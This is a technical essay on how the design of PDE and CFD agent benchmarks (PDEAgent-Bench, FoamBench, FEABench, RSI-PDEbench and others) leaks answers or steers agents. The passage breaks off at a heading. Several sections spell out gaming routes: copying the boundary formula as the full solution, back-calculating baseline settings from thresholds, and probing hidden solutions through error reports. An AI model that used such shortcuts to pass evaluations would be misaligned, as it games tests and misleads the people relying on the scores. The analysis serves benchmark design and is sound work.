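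This is a real difficulty, but Dong and colleagues' figures don't show that it caused the failures. In the 42 convection–diffusion cases of the main test, none of the programs from mini-swe-agent, OpenHands or the bare Claude model ran to completion. Four from CodePDE and fourteen from AutoPDE did, and all eighteen passed. A badly chosen τ would normally make the answer inaccurate rather than crash the program. It could stop a program if the linear solver failed to converge, but so could an ordinary coding mistake, and they don't report how many failures had each cause.

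The one successful program described in detail also casts doubt on the explanation. It solved a case with ε = 0.01 and β = (10, 10), using quadratic elements and 100 cells per side, and set τ to h/2|β|. With h/2 in place of h, the formula gives only 36% of that value. The solution was also supposed to have a thin boundary layer about ε/|β| = 0.0007 wide, which is a fourteenth of a cell. Yet the error was 5.85 × 10⁻⁷, about 930 times smaller than the limit. The exact solution was almost certainly smooth, with no thin layer, so the settings didn't have to match closely.

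The runs with GPT 5.1 are better evidence of poor numerical choices because more of the programs ran. Of mini-swe-agent's 42 programs, 28 ran and 16 passed, so 12 ran but were too inaccurate or too slow. OpenHands had 8 such programs and AutoPDE had 6. Ill-matched values may well explain some of these failures, but so could mistakes in the equations.

### Words that steer without numbers

The wording of a description can also push an agent toward a particular answer. *AUTOFOAM* (Neelan and Seshaditya, 2026) describes this as a common failure in early agents for OpenFOAM, the fluid-simulation package, where words about the geometry led models to the wrong type of solver. In its example, a model picks simpleFoam, which computes steady flow, for vortices that keep breaking away behind an object. That flow never becomes steady, so simpleFoam is the wrong choice however good the mesh is.

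They give no figures for how often this happened, so it is an observation from practice, not a measured effect. It is plausible, though, because many familiar shapes are usually paired with steady solvers, and 74 of the 110 prompts in Neelan and Seshaditya's test set call for simpleFoam. A word like "airfoil" might be enough to make a model default to simpleFoam.

AutoFOAM takes the choice of solver away from the model. The model only extracts physical facts from the request, such as whether the flow changes over time, and a fixed table then selects the solver. The selected solver matched the expected one for 106 of the 110 prompts. This design is sensible for a working tool, but a benchmark that did the same would no longer test the agent's choice of solver.

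Role-only descriptions can steer an agent in the same way. "Choose a preconditioner" presupposes an iterative solver, although a direct solver may be simpler and faster on a small two-dimensional problem. "Choose a stabilisation method" presupposes that the problem needs one. Both would pass a check that looks only for numbers. "Decide how to solve the linear system" and "decide whether the method needs stabilisation" name the same decisions and leave the answers open.

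### How much is left to test?

How much a role-only description gives away depends mainly on whether a program can run without the agent having made the decision.

| Decision | Can the agent overlook it? | What remains after naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh resolution, element degree, time step | No, the program needs a value | Nearly everything: finding values that are accurate and fast enough |
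| Linear solver, preconditioner, tolerance | Yes, the library often has defaults | Most of it: judging whether the default suits the matrix and the error limit |
| Explicit or implicit time stepping | Partly, since any scheme is one or the other | Working out whether the problem is stiff |
| Stabilisation, fixing the pressure level in an enclosed flow | Yes, the program may run without it | Much less: the form and strength of the remedy |

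For the decisions in the top row, the rule in *PDEAgent-Bench* barely weakens the test. The benchmark's own template experiment is consistent with this. The template left blanks for the mesh, elements and solver settings, which draws attention to those decisions at least as strongly as a list would, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on DOLFINx rose by only about two points.

The bottom row needs more care because knowing that a problem needs stabilisation is a large part of the expertise, and a list that mentions stabilisation only in the cases that need it gives that part away. This could easily happen in PDEAgent-Bench, where whoever writes a case decides what to list. A designer can avoid it by using the same list for every case and phrasing each optional item as a question, such as whether to use stabilisation. The agent then knows that stabilisation is sometimes necessary, but still has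 to work out whether this case needs it. To find out whether agents think of stabilisation unaided, the designer has to leave it off the list.

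## What else in a specification can give the answer away?

A specification that recommends no mesh, time step or solver can still contain the solution. In all four worked examples in *PDEAgent-Bench*, the formula the agent receives for the boundary values is also the hidden exact solution. An agent that noticed this could pass without making any numerical decisions.

### The solution in the boundary data

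A solver for a steady problem usually needs the value of the unknown along the edge of the domain. When an evaluator builds a case from a manufactured solution, the easiest way to supply these values is to paste in the solution's formula, but that formula also gives the answer everywhere inside the domain.

One of the four examples is a convection–diffusion problem on a unit square, with diffusivity 0.05 and flow velocity (2, 2). The hidden solution is sin(2πx)·sin(2πy). The agent's record gives the boundary value as "sin(2\*pi\*x)\*sin(2\*pi\*y)" and asks for the solution on a grid of 100 by 100 points. The evaluator passes this record to the submitted program, so the program could do the following:

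1. Read the boundary formula from the record.
2. Build the output grid from the dimensions in the same record.
3. Evaluate the formula at all 10,000 points, including those in the interior.
4. Save the values in the required file, with a second file that reports success.

None of these steps involves a mesh or a linear system. The reference solution comes from evaluating the same formula at the same points, so the program's answer would differ from it only by rounding, about 10⁻¹⁶, which is well below this case's limit of 9.02 × 10⁻⁴. The program would also use almost none of the 31.2 seconds allowed.

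Nothing else in the evaluation would stop it. The evaluator's only evidence of a program's method is the output files, the runtime and some optional diagnostics. The program could fill in a plausible mesh resolution and element degree, because the diagnostics don't affect the verdict.

Nearly the same program would work for the other three examples, without using their equations. On a disc, or a square with a hole, it would have to mark the grid points outside the domain as missing. In the elasticity example, the boundary data give two components of the displacement and the task asks for its magnitude, so the program would need one more line to compute it.

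In these examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that built a mesh and solved the equation instead of copying the boundary formula. Their errors ranged from 6.50 × 10⁻⁹ to 9.92 × 10⁻⁴, far above rounding error. The convection–diffusion solver used quadratic elements on a 64 by 64 mesh and missed the accuracy limit by about 10%. Two of the other three solvers also failed, one on accuracy and one on runtime. All three would have passed if they had copied the formula.

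*PDEAgent-Bench* states that the agent's specification "does not expose the target solution field". This is true in the narrow sense that nothing in the record identifies the formula as the answer. But an agent can test whether it is the answer by substituting it into the equation and checking that the result matches the source term.

### How much could copying have affected the scores?

Manufactured solutions account for 536 of the 645 cases. If the boundary data gave away the answer in all of them, a copying program could pass up to 83% of the benchmark, compared with 54.1% for the best model. The real figure is probably lower because some boundary conditions fix a gradient instead of a value, and a program can't read a hidden pressure from boundary data for velocity. The four examples aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common the problem is. Anyone with the case files could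 measure this by making the same substitution in every case.

The published scores suggest that few models took the shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 349 cases on DOLFINx, well short of 536. Many of the failed programs also crashed, which a copying program would rarely do because it needs only basic array operations.

This doesn't rule out occasional copying. The root-mean-square error of Gemini's passing solutions was 2.76 × 10⁻⁴, but a few large errors dominate a root mean square, so a minority of near-zero errors would hardly change it. A near-zero error also wouldn't prove that a program had copied. The benchmark's calibration baseline solves the equation, yet its error in one case is only 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which can happen when the exact solution is a polynomial that the elements represent perfectly.

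The risk isn't hypothetical, though, as the copied solutions on Linghu and Wang's benchmark show.

### Why fixing the boundary data isn't enough

The record in the convection–diffusion example could have avoided this leak by giving the boundary value as 0. The hidden solution is zero on the whole boundary, since sin(2πx) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and sin(2πy) at y = 0 and y = 1. A program that copied the boundary value onto the grid would return a field of zeros, with a relative error of 100%.

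The Helmholtz example on a disc is almost as simple. Its hidden solution is exp(−r²), where r is the distance from the centre. The disc has a radius of 0.4, so the solution equals exp(−0.16) ≈ 0.852 everywhere on the boundary. Using that constant across the whole disc would give a relative error of about 9%, but the limit is 10⁻⁶.

No constant works for the other two. Around the hole in the square, for instance, the solution varies between 0.809 and 0.815. A case author can still break the shortcut by adding a term that is zero on the boundary. For the square with a hole, this could be

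g = sin(πx)·sin(πy) + 50·x(1−x)·y(1−y)·[(x−0.5)² + (y−0.5)² − 0.04]

The added term is zero on all four sides of the square, where x or y is 0 or 1, and on the circle of radius 0.2 around the hole, so a solver that uses g only on the boundary gets the right values. A program that copies g into the interior gets 0.649 at the point (0.25, 0.25), where the solution is 0.5. An agent that reads the formula closely could still remove the added term, so this works better against careless copying than against a deliberate search for the answer.

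The source term is harder to fix because it also comes from the hidden solution. The table shows the result of applying each equation to its hidden solution u.

| Example | Hidden solution u | Source term |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz on a disc, k = 8 | exp(−r²) | −(60 + 4r²)·u |
| Convection–diffusion | sin(2πx)·sin(2πy) | 0.4π²·u + 4π·sin(2π(x + y)) |
| Elasticity on a quarter-disc | (sin πx·sin πy, cos πx·cos πy) | 7.59·u |
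| Helmholtz on a square with a hole, k = 15 | sin(πx)·sin(πy) | −205.3·u |

In the last two, the source is the solution multiplied by a constant. An agent could guess that the solution is a multiple of the source f and substitute a·f into the equation to find a. For the square with a hole, this gives a = 1/(2π² − 225), and a·f matches the boundary values around the hole.

Time-dependent problems can reveal their solutions in a similar way. If the hidden solution of a heat problem were e^(−t)·sin(πx)·sin(πy), the initial condition would be the sine product and the source term would contain the decay factor.

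Finding a solution like this is real mathematics, but it isn't the skill the benchmark is meant to test. The evaluator can't withhold the source term because it is part of the problem. The designer can make the source harder to recognise by combining several unrelated terms in the manufactured solution, or can use cases without a known formula, like the 109 in PDEAgent-Bench with numerical references. These cases are immune to this shortcut, but their references are approximate and take more work to validate.

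### A form of the benchmark that gave the formula outright

Dong and colleagues say the 191-case version of the benchmark included the exact solution in its prompts. Their paper links to the same code repository as the paper on the 645-case version, but the two versions differ in much more than the number of cases.

| | 191-case form | 645-case form |
|---|---|---|
| Equation families | 8, plus 50 Poisson cases scored separately | 11 |
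| Software libraries | DOLFINx | DOLFINx, Firedrake and deal.II |
| Exact solution | In the prompt for manufactured cases | Withheld, according to the paper |
| Error and runtime limits | In the prompt | Withheld |
| Multipliers that set the limits | Chosen case by case | 10 for error and 3 for runtime in every case |
| Physics and reference settings | In one block of the case record | In separate blocks |
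| Time limit per case | 600 seconds | 300 seconds |

The papers therefore seem to describe two different forms of the benchmark, so their accounts of the prompt could both be correct. Dong and colleagues cite the benchmark under a title that doesn't mention multiple libraries, which fits this reading. But neither paper explains how the two forms are related, and the differences alone aren't enough to tell which came first or whether someone removed the formula because it was a leak.

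The prompt may have included the exact solution because AutoPDE tunes its settings against the measured error, and measuring that error directly requires a correct answer to compare with. Without one, the agent could only estimate the error by checking how much the result changed on a finer mesh.

An agent can therefore use a leaked formula and still solve the equation. In the trace that Dong and colleagues print, the solver's error was 5.85 × 10⁻⁷, which is much too large for a copied formula. But the agent could have tuned its mesh against the true error, which makes choosing a mesh much easier. The label "manufactured_solution" in the agent's notes is only weak evidence that it had recognised the formula, because the template it was filling in gives that label as an example.

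The 191-case records create another risk because they store the reference solver's mesh, element degree and solver options in the same block as the equation and domain. If a script copied the whole block into the prompt, the agent would get the reference settings too. Dong and colleagues don't report that this happened. The 645-case form makes the mistake less likely by keeping the settings in a separate block.

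### What a threshold reveals

An agent that knows how the evaluator sets the limits can use them to calculate the baseline's error and runtime. In the convection–diffusion example, the error limit is 9.02 × 10⁻⁴ and the runtime limit is 31.2 seconds. Dividing these by the published multipliers of 10 and 3 gives a baseline error of 9.02 × 10⁻⁵ and a baseline runtime of 10.4 seconds.

If the agent can also measure its own error, it can estimate the baseline's mesh. Suppose it tries quadratic elements with 32 cells per side and gets an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times the baseline's. Halving the cell size divides the error by eight, so the baseline probably used about 64 cells per side if it also used quadratic elements.

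A limit of exactly 10⁻⁶ reveals less about the mesh, but it can reveal that an exact formula exists. All 155 PDEAgent-Bench cases at this floor are manufactured, so an agent that knew the benchmark could infer from the number that there was a formula worth looking for.

The 645-case prompts avoid this by leaving out the limits. A designer who wants to state the required accuracy, as SimulCost does, can still hide most of the information about the baseline by rounding the limits. If the evaluator rounds every limit to the nearest power of ten, the agent can infer the baseline's error only to within a factor of ten. For quadratic elements, this leaves the number of cells per side uncertain by a factor of about 2.15. The evaluator should also score against the rounded limit, since it would be unfair to fail an agent that met the published one.

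### What an error report reveals

In the three-attempt test, an agent that fails on accuracy may see its exact relative error. This is a measurement against the hidden solution, and each one reveals a little about it. Suppose the agent submits the same constant c at every grid point. The error e then satisfies

e² = 1 + (N·c² − 2c·Σvᵢ) / Σvᵢ²

where N is the number of grid points and the vᵢ are the hidden values. Two such submissions with different constants give two equations, from which the agent can work out the average of the hidden values and the average of their squares.

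Each report generally supplies one equation, so an agent would need about 10,000 reports to recover all 10,000 values in the field. With three attempts, it gets at most two reports before its last submission. *PDEAgent-Bench* is right that an agent can't directly reconstruct the solution from this feedback.

The reports are more useful to an agent that has guessed the form of the answer. Suppose it suspects that the solution is a·sin(πx)·sin(πy) but doesn't know a. It submits the formula with a = 1 and learns that the relative error is 0.5. This means |1 − a| / |a| = 0.5, so a is either 2 or 2/3. It can try one on the second attempt and, if that fails, the other on the third.

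An evaluator can limit this by reporting the error only roughly, or by giving feedback on cases that don't count towards the score. *RSI-PDEbench* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. An agent gets 256 sampled values of a solution and a list of possible equations, and has to write a program that identifies the equation and its coefficients and then solves the problem. During each development run, the agent can submit up to 30 versions for validation and see how accurate they are. The evaluator then freezes the program and scores it on other cases, so the agent gains little by using the accuracy reports to reconstruct a validation answer.

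### Example code, output fields and file names

Example code can reveal settings that were left out of the prose. In PDEAgent-Bench, a generic mesh size in a library guide would be a leak if it matched the hidden settings. This could easily happen by accident if the same person wrote the guide and the baseline solver and used the same familiar values in both.

Dong and colleagues' tests of CodePDE suggest that example code can matter. CodePDE gave the model a template written for the equation's family, generated three programs and chose one. With Claude Opus 4.6, it passed 18 of the 19 Helmholtz cases, while the bare model passed 5. With GPT 5.1, however, CodePDE passed 7 and the bare model passed 13. Choosing from three programs may explain some of the gain with Claude. The paper doesn't list the values in the templates, so we can't tell whether any effect came from the numbers, the method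 or the layout of the code.

Output fields, like lists of decisions, give away information when they vary between cases, for instance if a field for a stabilisation parameter appears only where one is needed. PDEAgent-Bench avoids this by using one general list of diagnostic fields, which includes entries such as Newton iterations (used for nonlinear equations) even though many of its problems are linear.

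Names can also give information away. The case in AutoPDE's printed trace is called "convdiff_high_pe", which means convection–diffusion with a high Péclet number. An agent that reads this name would know to expect trouble from the flow term. The name is harmless here because the agent can calculate the Péclet number of 1,000 from the velocity and diffusivity, but a name ending in "manufactured" or "needs_supg" would not be. The 645-case form is safer because it keeps the case's identifier and difficulty tags out of the prompt.

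### Published answers

The public release of PDEAgent-Bench includes case records and experiment logs as well as thresholds and scripts. According to the documentation, the case records hold the calibration settings and information about the reference solution. The logs contain the full source code and output of the submitted programs, and record whether each one passed.

These logs could help a later model more than the calibration settings could. A model trained on them might see a task's full prompt next to a program that passed the task. It would then be given the same prompt in the test, because the benchmark's script always produces the same text from the same record. An agent that can search the web while it writes its code wouldn't need to have trained on the material, because it could search for the source term and find the record.

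Publication also lets other researchers check the scoring. They can easily see the problem with the boundary data because the paper prints the agent's record next to the evaluator's hidden formula.

A benchmark can keep most of these benefits by publishing the program that generates the cases while keeping the test cases secret. For their main noise-free test, Lu and colleagues generate the training and validation cases from public random seeds and the 210 test cases from a separate secret. The 160 cases in their noisy-data test come from a public release that anyone can regenerate, so they describe it as a diagnostic test rather than a fresh secret one.

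Secret seeds don't prevent leakage through the benchmark's maintainers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the maintainers looked at benchmark results when making design choices, including rules about how agents may use the known physical functions. The agents never saw the test scores during their runs, but decisions based on those scores could still have favoured methods that happened to suit these test cases. The authors therefore don't treat their results as estimates from an untouched test set.

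### Checks for copied labels

In *RSI-PDEbench*, feedback on the training cases can reveal the correct equation and its coefficients. A program could store these labels and return them later without learning to identify an equation from data. RSI-PDE, the agent framework that Lu and colleagues built for the benchmark, therefore runs "label-copy checks" on each proposed program before using a validation attempt on it.

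The paper mentions these checks only briefly. It doesn't explain how they recognise a copied label or report how often they caught one, so there is no evidence of how well they work. It describes them as part of RSI-PDE and doesn't say whether the competing Claude Code and Codex agents faced the same checks. Using new test cases probably protects better, since a coefficient stored from a training case is of little use when the test case has a different one.

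Neither defence would necessarily stop a program from copying boundary data. Such a program stores no labels, and it works just as well on new cases because each comes with its own boundary formula. Lu and colleagues supply the boundary values as functions that the program can call. In one dimension the boundary is only two points, so a function that depends only on time gives little information about the interior. In two dimensions, a function that returned the exact solution at any point would allow the same shortcut as in PDEAgent-Bench. The paper doesn't specify what the functions return away from the boundary or how programs are allowed to use them.

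The benchmark deliberately gives away part of the answer in the 256 samples. If the solution is smooth and the samples have no noise, a program might fit a surface through them accurately enough to meet the 0.2% error limit without identifying the equation. It could then pass, because the evaluator scores the solution, not the name of the equation. This would be legitimate, since the rules allow learned methods as well as classical ones, but it would make the pass rate a poorer measure of how well agents identify equations.

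Software benchmarks can have a similar problem. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix a bug described in a real issue report, and the benchmark then runs tests on the repaired code. If the report includes the corrected line, the agent can paste it in and pass the tests without understanding the fault. Removing the line would make the task less realistic, because it would alter a genuine report. Removing the leak from a PDE case doesn't have this drawback, because replacing "sin(2\*pi\*x)\*sin(2\*pi\*y)" with "0" on the boundary doesn't change the physical problem.

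## How can one stated value change a score?

In the *PDEAgent-Bench* convection–diffusion example, where the boundary formula revealed the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's solver failed so narrowly that a single number in the prompt could have reversed the result. The solver used quadratic elements and SUPG-style stabilisation, and its error was 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ against a limit of 9.02 × 10⁻⁴. It took 2.08 of the 31.2 seconds allowed, so it had plenty of time for a finer mesh.

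### A near miss on a 64 by 64 mesh

Suppose the prompt had recommended a mesh size, and the model had used it without changing anything else in its program. Assuming the cubic rule for quadratic elements (third-order convergence), an N by N mesh gives

error(N) = 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ · (64/N)³

Runtime is harder to predict. If solve time is proportional to the number of unknowns, it grows as N². But the model chose GMRES, an iterative solver, with a preconditioner that usually needs more iterations on finer meshes, so growth closer to N³ is plausible. The runtimes below cover both possibilities. Only the 64 by 64 row was measured, and the others were calculated.

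| Mesh | Error | Runtime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.3–0.5 s | Fail on accuracy |
| 64 by 64 (measured) | 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.08 s | Fail on accuracy |
| 80 by 80 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3–4.1 s | Pass |
| 128 by 128 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8–17 s | Pass |
| 256 by 256 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 33–133 s | Fail on runtime |

Recommending 80 would have turned the failure into a pass. Recommending 32 would have put the error at almost nine times the limit, and recommending 256, which sounds cautious, would have made the solver too slow.

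By the same formula, the coarsest passing mesh is 67 by 67, only three more cells per side than the 64 the model chose. A stated number could therefore change the score even if the agent didn't copy it. A meaningless placeholder of 128 would move the choice from 64 to 67 if the agent's logarithmic anchoring index were about 0.07. Jhang's index for random numbers was below 0.07 for gpt-oss-120b and far above it for Qwen3-8B. If those results carried over, the placeholder would move gpt-oss-120b to a mesh just short of passing, while Qwen3-8B would pass easily.

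The results for 32 and 80 cells don't depend much on the cubic rule. Even if the error fell only in proportion to the cell size, 80 cells per side would give an error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴, which passes, and 32 would give 2.0 × 10⁻³, which fails. The results would change if most of the error came from something other than the mesh, such as a linear solver that stopped too early.

The stabilisation is another plausible cause of Gemini's error. Dokken and colleagues' Poisson problem has a solution with the same wavelength, and quadratic elements on a 16 by 16 mesh solved it with a relative error of about 0.0011. By the cubic rule, a 64 by 64 mesh would reduce that to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Gemini's error was nearly 60 times larger, though the comparison is rough because the equations differ. The Péclet number for a single cell, |β|h/2ε, is about 0.44 here, and the plain method normally doesn't produce oscillations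 when this number is below 1. A SUPG term that omits the diffusion part of the equation, a common shortcut, would add its own error.

This is a guess, since the paper only summarises the program. If it's right, the model could have passed with the mesh it chose by leaving out the stabilisation. Recommending an 80 by 80 mesh would then have let it pass while hiding the actual mistake.

### From one case to a whole benchmark

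Across many cases, a good recommended value inflates scores and a bad one deflates them. If all the agents copy the value, the gap between strong and weak agents shrinks. If some copy more readily than others, the ranking can change. A simple model covers all four distortions:

score = (1 − c)·s + c·g

Here c is the share of cases in which an agent copies the stated value, s is its pass rate when it chooses its own value, and g is the share of cases in which the stated value passes.

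Suppose agent A passes 70% of cases and agent B passes 40% when they choose their own values. A good value would pass in 90% of cases and a bad one in 10%.

| Invented scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No value stated | 70% | 40% |
| Good value, both copy it in 90% of cases | 88% | 85% |
| Bad value, both copy it in 90% of cases | 16% | 13% |
| Good value, A copies in 20% of cases and B in 90% | 74% | 85% |
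| Bad value, A copies in 20% of cases and B in 90% | 58% | 13% |

When both agents copy equally often, the gap between their scores is (1 − c) times its original size, however good or bad the value is. Here it falls from 30 points to 3, a gap that a benchmark of a few hundred cases couldn't reliably detect. In the fourth row, B overtakes A although A is much better at choosing a mesh. With these copying rates, that happens whenever the stated value passes in more than about 74% of cases. The bad value in the last row exaggerates A's lead.

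In the model, an agent's decision to copy does not depend on how good its own choice would have been. An agent that copied only when unsure would gain more from a good value and lose less to a bad one.

Agents differ in the choices that a recommended value would replace. *PDEAgent-Bench* reports that, for elliptic problems such as the Poisson equation, the average mesh resolution of passing solvers on DOLFINx was 73 for Opus 4.7, 93 for GPT-5.4 and 153 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's solvers had about 173,000 unknowns on average, compared with about 32,000 for GPT-5.4's, and the paper describes DeepSeek's approach as close to brute-force refinement. These averages show a difference in judgement that would disappear if the prompt recommended a mesh resolution and every agent used it, but they don't rank the models, because each average covers a different set of passed cases.

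A stated value can also affect two agents differently even if they follow it equally closely. On DOLFINx, GPT-5.4's passing solutions had a root-mean-square error of 2.16 × 10⁻³, ten times that of Opus 4.7's. *PDEAgent-Bench* takes this as a sign that more of GPT-5.4's passes were marginal. If so, a recommendation that made every mesh slightly coarser would cause GPT-5.4 to lose more passes than Opus 4.7.

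### Benchmarks that state the settings

Some benchmarks put numerical settings in the prompt on purpose. *MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on eight OpenFOAM tasks. One prompt asks for a turbulent flow in a cavity with "grid 15\*15\*1". Four prompts give a grid, another gives a time step, and six name the solver. Chen and colleagues reason that a typical user would supply essentials such as the solver and mesh and leave out the rest.

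A run passes if it finishes and a person confirms that it meets all of the user's requirements. The test doesn't compare the result with a reference solution. The prompt specifies a grid of 15 by 15 cells, so an agent that reasonably judged this too coarse for a turbulent flow and used 60 by 60 would fail for not following the prompt.

The agent tried each task ten times. It passed 95% of its runs on the four tasks that stated a grid and 75% on the four that didn't. The two cavity tasks show a similar pattern. On the one that stated the grid, solver and turbulence model, the agent passed all ten runs without any corrections. On the one that stated none of these, it passed six and needed an average of 12.5 rounds of correction. These differences may not be due to the stated settings, because the tasks also differ in their physics, and one difficult task, with a pass rate of 40%, accounts for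 much of the gap between the groups.

The meaning of a stated time step depends on the solver. The prompt specifies "deltaT = 1" and an end time of 100 for rhoSimpleFoam, which computes steady flow. In a steady solver these settings only count iterations, so together they specify 100 iterations. An agent that copied the 1 into a simulation of changing flow could easily get a useless result.

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the physics and checks the answers. Its FoamBench test has 110 basic tasks, ten variations of each of 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, and 16 advanced tasks with changes such as new geometries. The prompts name the exact solver for consistency and give the time step so that the evaluator can compare the result with a reference run. The basic example printed in the paper, a fast gas flow over a step, specifies rhoCentralFoam and a "timestep of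 0.002".

That prompt doesn't specify a mesh, because Somasekharan and colleagues expect the agent to find the geometry in a tutorial. But the time step still indicates roughly how small the cells can be. The gas enters at 3 m/s, so it travels 0.006 m in one step, and cells much smaller than that would risk instability.

In the printed advanced example, water-like flow passes a diamond-shaped obstacle in a channel 15 units long and 5 high. The agent designs its own mesh, but the prompt sets a time step of 0.5 seconds, a limit of 10,000 cells and a maximum Courant number of 1, which means the flow can cross roughly one cell per step. These numbers are hard to satisfy together. If the agent used all 10,000 cells, they would average about 0.09 units across, and a flow of 1 unit per second would cross nearly six of them per step. To keep the Courant number at 1 with a fixed step, the cells would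 have to be at least 0.5 units wide, so only about two would fit across the obstacle.

OpenFOAM can avoid this conflict by shortening the time step automatically to respect a Courant limit, in which case 0.5 is only the starting value. An agent that understands this can build a fine mesh and still follow the prompt, but one that fixes the step at 0.5 has to break the Courant limit or use a very coarse mesh. The prompt therefore tests some numerical judgement, although much of the task is working out what the stated values mean.

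CFDCodeBench, another part of the same suite, specifies much less. Its 24 tasks require Python programs. The printed example gives the equation, boundary conditions, starting state and time span, but no mesh or time step. It names the finite difference method but also includes an instruction to choose a suitable method. The evaluator checks the error and also refines the mesh and time step to see whether the error falls, so a program that gets a good answer by luck on one mesh can still fail.

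### What the score measures when the settings are given

A task with stated settings can still be difficult. An OpenFOAM case typically has six or seven configuration files with 300 to 600 lines in total. Names, units and boundaries have to agree across all of them, and a mismatch can stop the run. An engineer who has already chosen the mesh and solver needs help writing these files correctly. Fixing the settings also makes it easier to compare the output with a reference run. A benchmark that states the settings can fairly test how well an agent translates a description into solver input.

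When a task states the settings, a high score is little evidence that the agent could have chosen them. An agent that merely copies a time step of 0.002 gets the same result as one that understands why it is 0.002. A low score isn't evidence of poor numerical judgement either, because a misspelt keyword can make a run fail even when the settings are good.

The effect of mesh choice also depends on the accuracy limit. FoamBench accepts a solution if its normalised mean squared error is at most 10%. Because that measure squares the errors, the limit corresponds to a relative error of √0.1, or about 0.32, on the scale that *PDEAgent-Bench* uses, where the median limit is 0.0023. By the cubic rule, Gemini's convection–diffusion solver could have met a limit of 0.32 with a mesh of only 10 by 10 cells, although the rule is unreliable on such a coarse mesh. For smooth problems like that one, the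 choice of mesh would barely affect whether a solution met a FoamBench-style limit, even if the prompt left that choice open.

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the difficulty of making modelling decisions from that of translating them into commands. In each of its 15 main problems, a model has to operate COMSOL, a commercial finite element program, to compute one target quantity. One version of each problem describes the physical set-up and leaves the modelling decisions to the model. The other, called Plan, spells out every step, so the model only has to turn the steps into commands. If decisions were the main obstacle, Plan should have been much easier.

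With one worked example in the prompt, 60% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's commands ran on the open version and 54% on Plan. When the prompt also listed the valid names for physics modules, the figures were 62% and 59%. These gaps are about the size of the statistical error, so they don't show that Plan was harder, but there is no sign that it helped.

Mudur and colleagues suggest that the model followed the wording of the plan too literally. For example, a plan might call for a "Heat Transfer in Solids" interface, while the command needs the name HeatTransfer. The share of module names that existed was 54% on the open version and 38% on Plan. With the list of valid names, it rose to 100% and 85%. The list helped this older model more than having the decisions made for it.

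The experiment provides little evidence about numerical settings, because hardly any of the programs got far enough for a mesh to matter. In these four tests, the model produced a valid target value for at most one problem out of 15. The correct value was 18.3 °C, and the answer within the 10% limit was 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature. Mudur and colleagues recognise that this was luck, because the program had not simulated the problem correctly.

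### Generic coding agents on these benchmarks

Newer agents do far better on some of these tests. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, ran four general-purpose coding agents on six benchmark sets. A harness is the software that lets a language model edit files, run commands and see the results. The table shows how many cases each agent passed, next to the published result for each benchmark's specialised system.

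| Benchmark (cases) | Specialised system | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench Basic (110) | 97 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 85 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, first version (8) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, second version (13) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| NL2FOAM (21) | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| MCP-SIM (12) | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| FEABench (15) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

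Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because FoamBench checks the computed fields, FEABench checks one number, and the others mainly check that the simulation runs. On FoamBench, Shi and Zhang found differences of roughly 20 points between a language model's judgement of whether a run succeeded and a strict check of the fields. All four agents scored 13 out of 13 on the second version of MetaOpenFOAM, despite differing by up to 21 cases on FoamBench. Stated settings could help close that gap between agents, but so could easy tasks or a lenient pass criterion, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

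Each configuration also had only one run, so a difference of one or two cases on the small benchmarks means very little. The specialised systems used older language models, which could explain some of the generic agents' lead on FoamBench.

The comparison may also understate the generic agents' lead. Somasekharan and colleagues tested Foam-Agent, an agent from the same family as the specialised system, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that 83.6% of its cases ran, but only 33.6% were also accurate. The specialised system's 97 cases amount to 88.2%, which looks more like a count of cases that ran. If it is, Shi and Zhang held their own generic agents to a stricter standard.

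Shi and Zhang also measured what happens when an agent sees a complete set of working settings. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89 of the 110 FoamBench cases without tutorials, 102 when it could open them and 106 when it had to read the relevant one first. Every case is a variation of a tutorial, so the right tutorial is close to a finished solution. It supplies the mesh, numerical schemes, file layout and correct syntax, so the gain of 17 cases doesn't show how much the numbers contributed. The same requirement added three passes on the 45 tasks from SimBench, a benchmark for a different simulator, and none on MCP-SIM, where the agent already passed everything.

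The FoamBench prompt tells the agent to keep the tutorial's mesh unless the task explicitly asks for a change, and not to refine it because it "looks too coarse". According to the prompt, a different mesh can produce fields that don't match the reference in size and fail the whole case. An agent with sound judgement could therefore lose a case by improving the mesh. Copying the tutorial can also cause failures. Shi and Zhang list "over-trusting the tutorial" among the ways their agents failed, where the agent adopted every setting and missed a boundary condition that the task description implied.

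In their prompt, Shi and Zhang illustrate the rule about keeping special regions with a water depth of 0.009 m over a bump, and tell the agent to keep such values even if the task asks for "uniform" starting conditions. One of the 11 FoamBench tutorials is a shallow-water flow over a square bump, and it accounts for ten of the 110 cases. An agent that took "uniform" literally might well get those cases wrong, so the example effectively shows it how to read an ambiguous test question.

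Claude Opus 4.6 beat the specialised system by nine cases. Shi and Zhang don't break the results down by tutorial, so we can't tell how many of the ten shallow-water cases depended on the hint. All four generic agents used the same prompt template, so comparing them with each other is fairer, but the specialised system's published score came from a different set-up. Rerunning the 110 cases without that example would show how much of the lead it explains.

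## When does withholding information make a task unfair?

Someone who hires an engineer to run a simulation usually says when the answer is due and how accurate it has to be, or at least what it is for. A *PDEAgent-Bench* agent learns only that hidden accuracy and time limits exist, so it has to guess what counts as good enough and can fail even if it guesses carefully.

### A solver that was too accurate to pass

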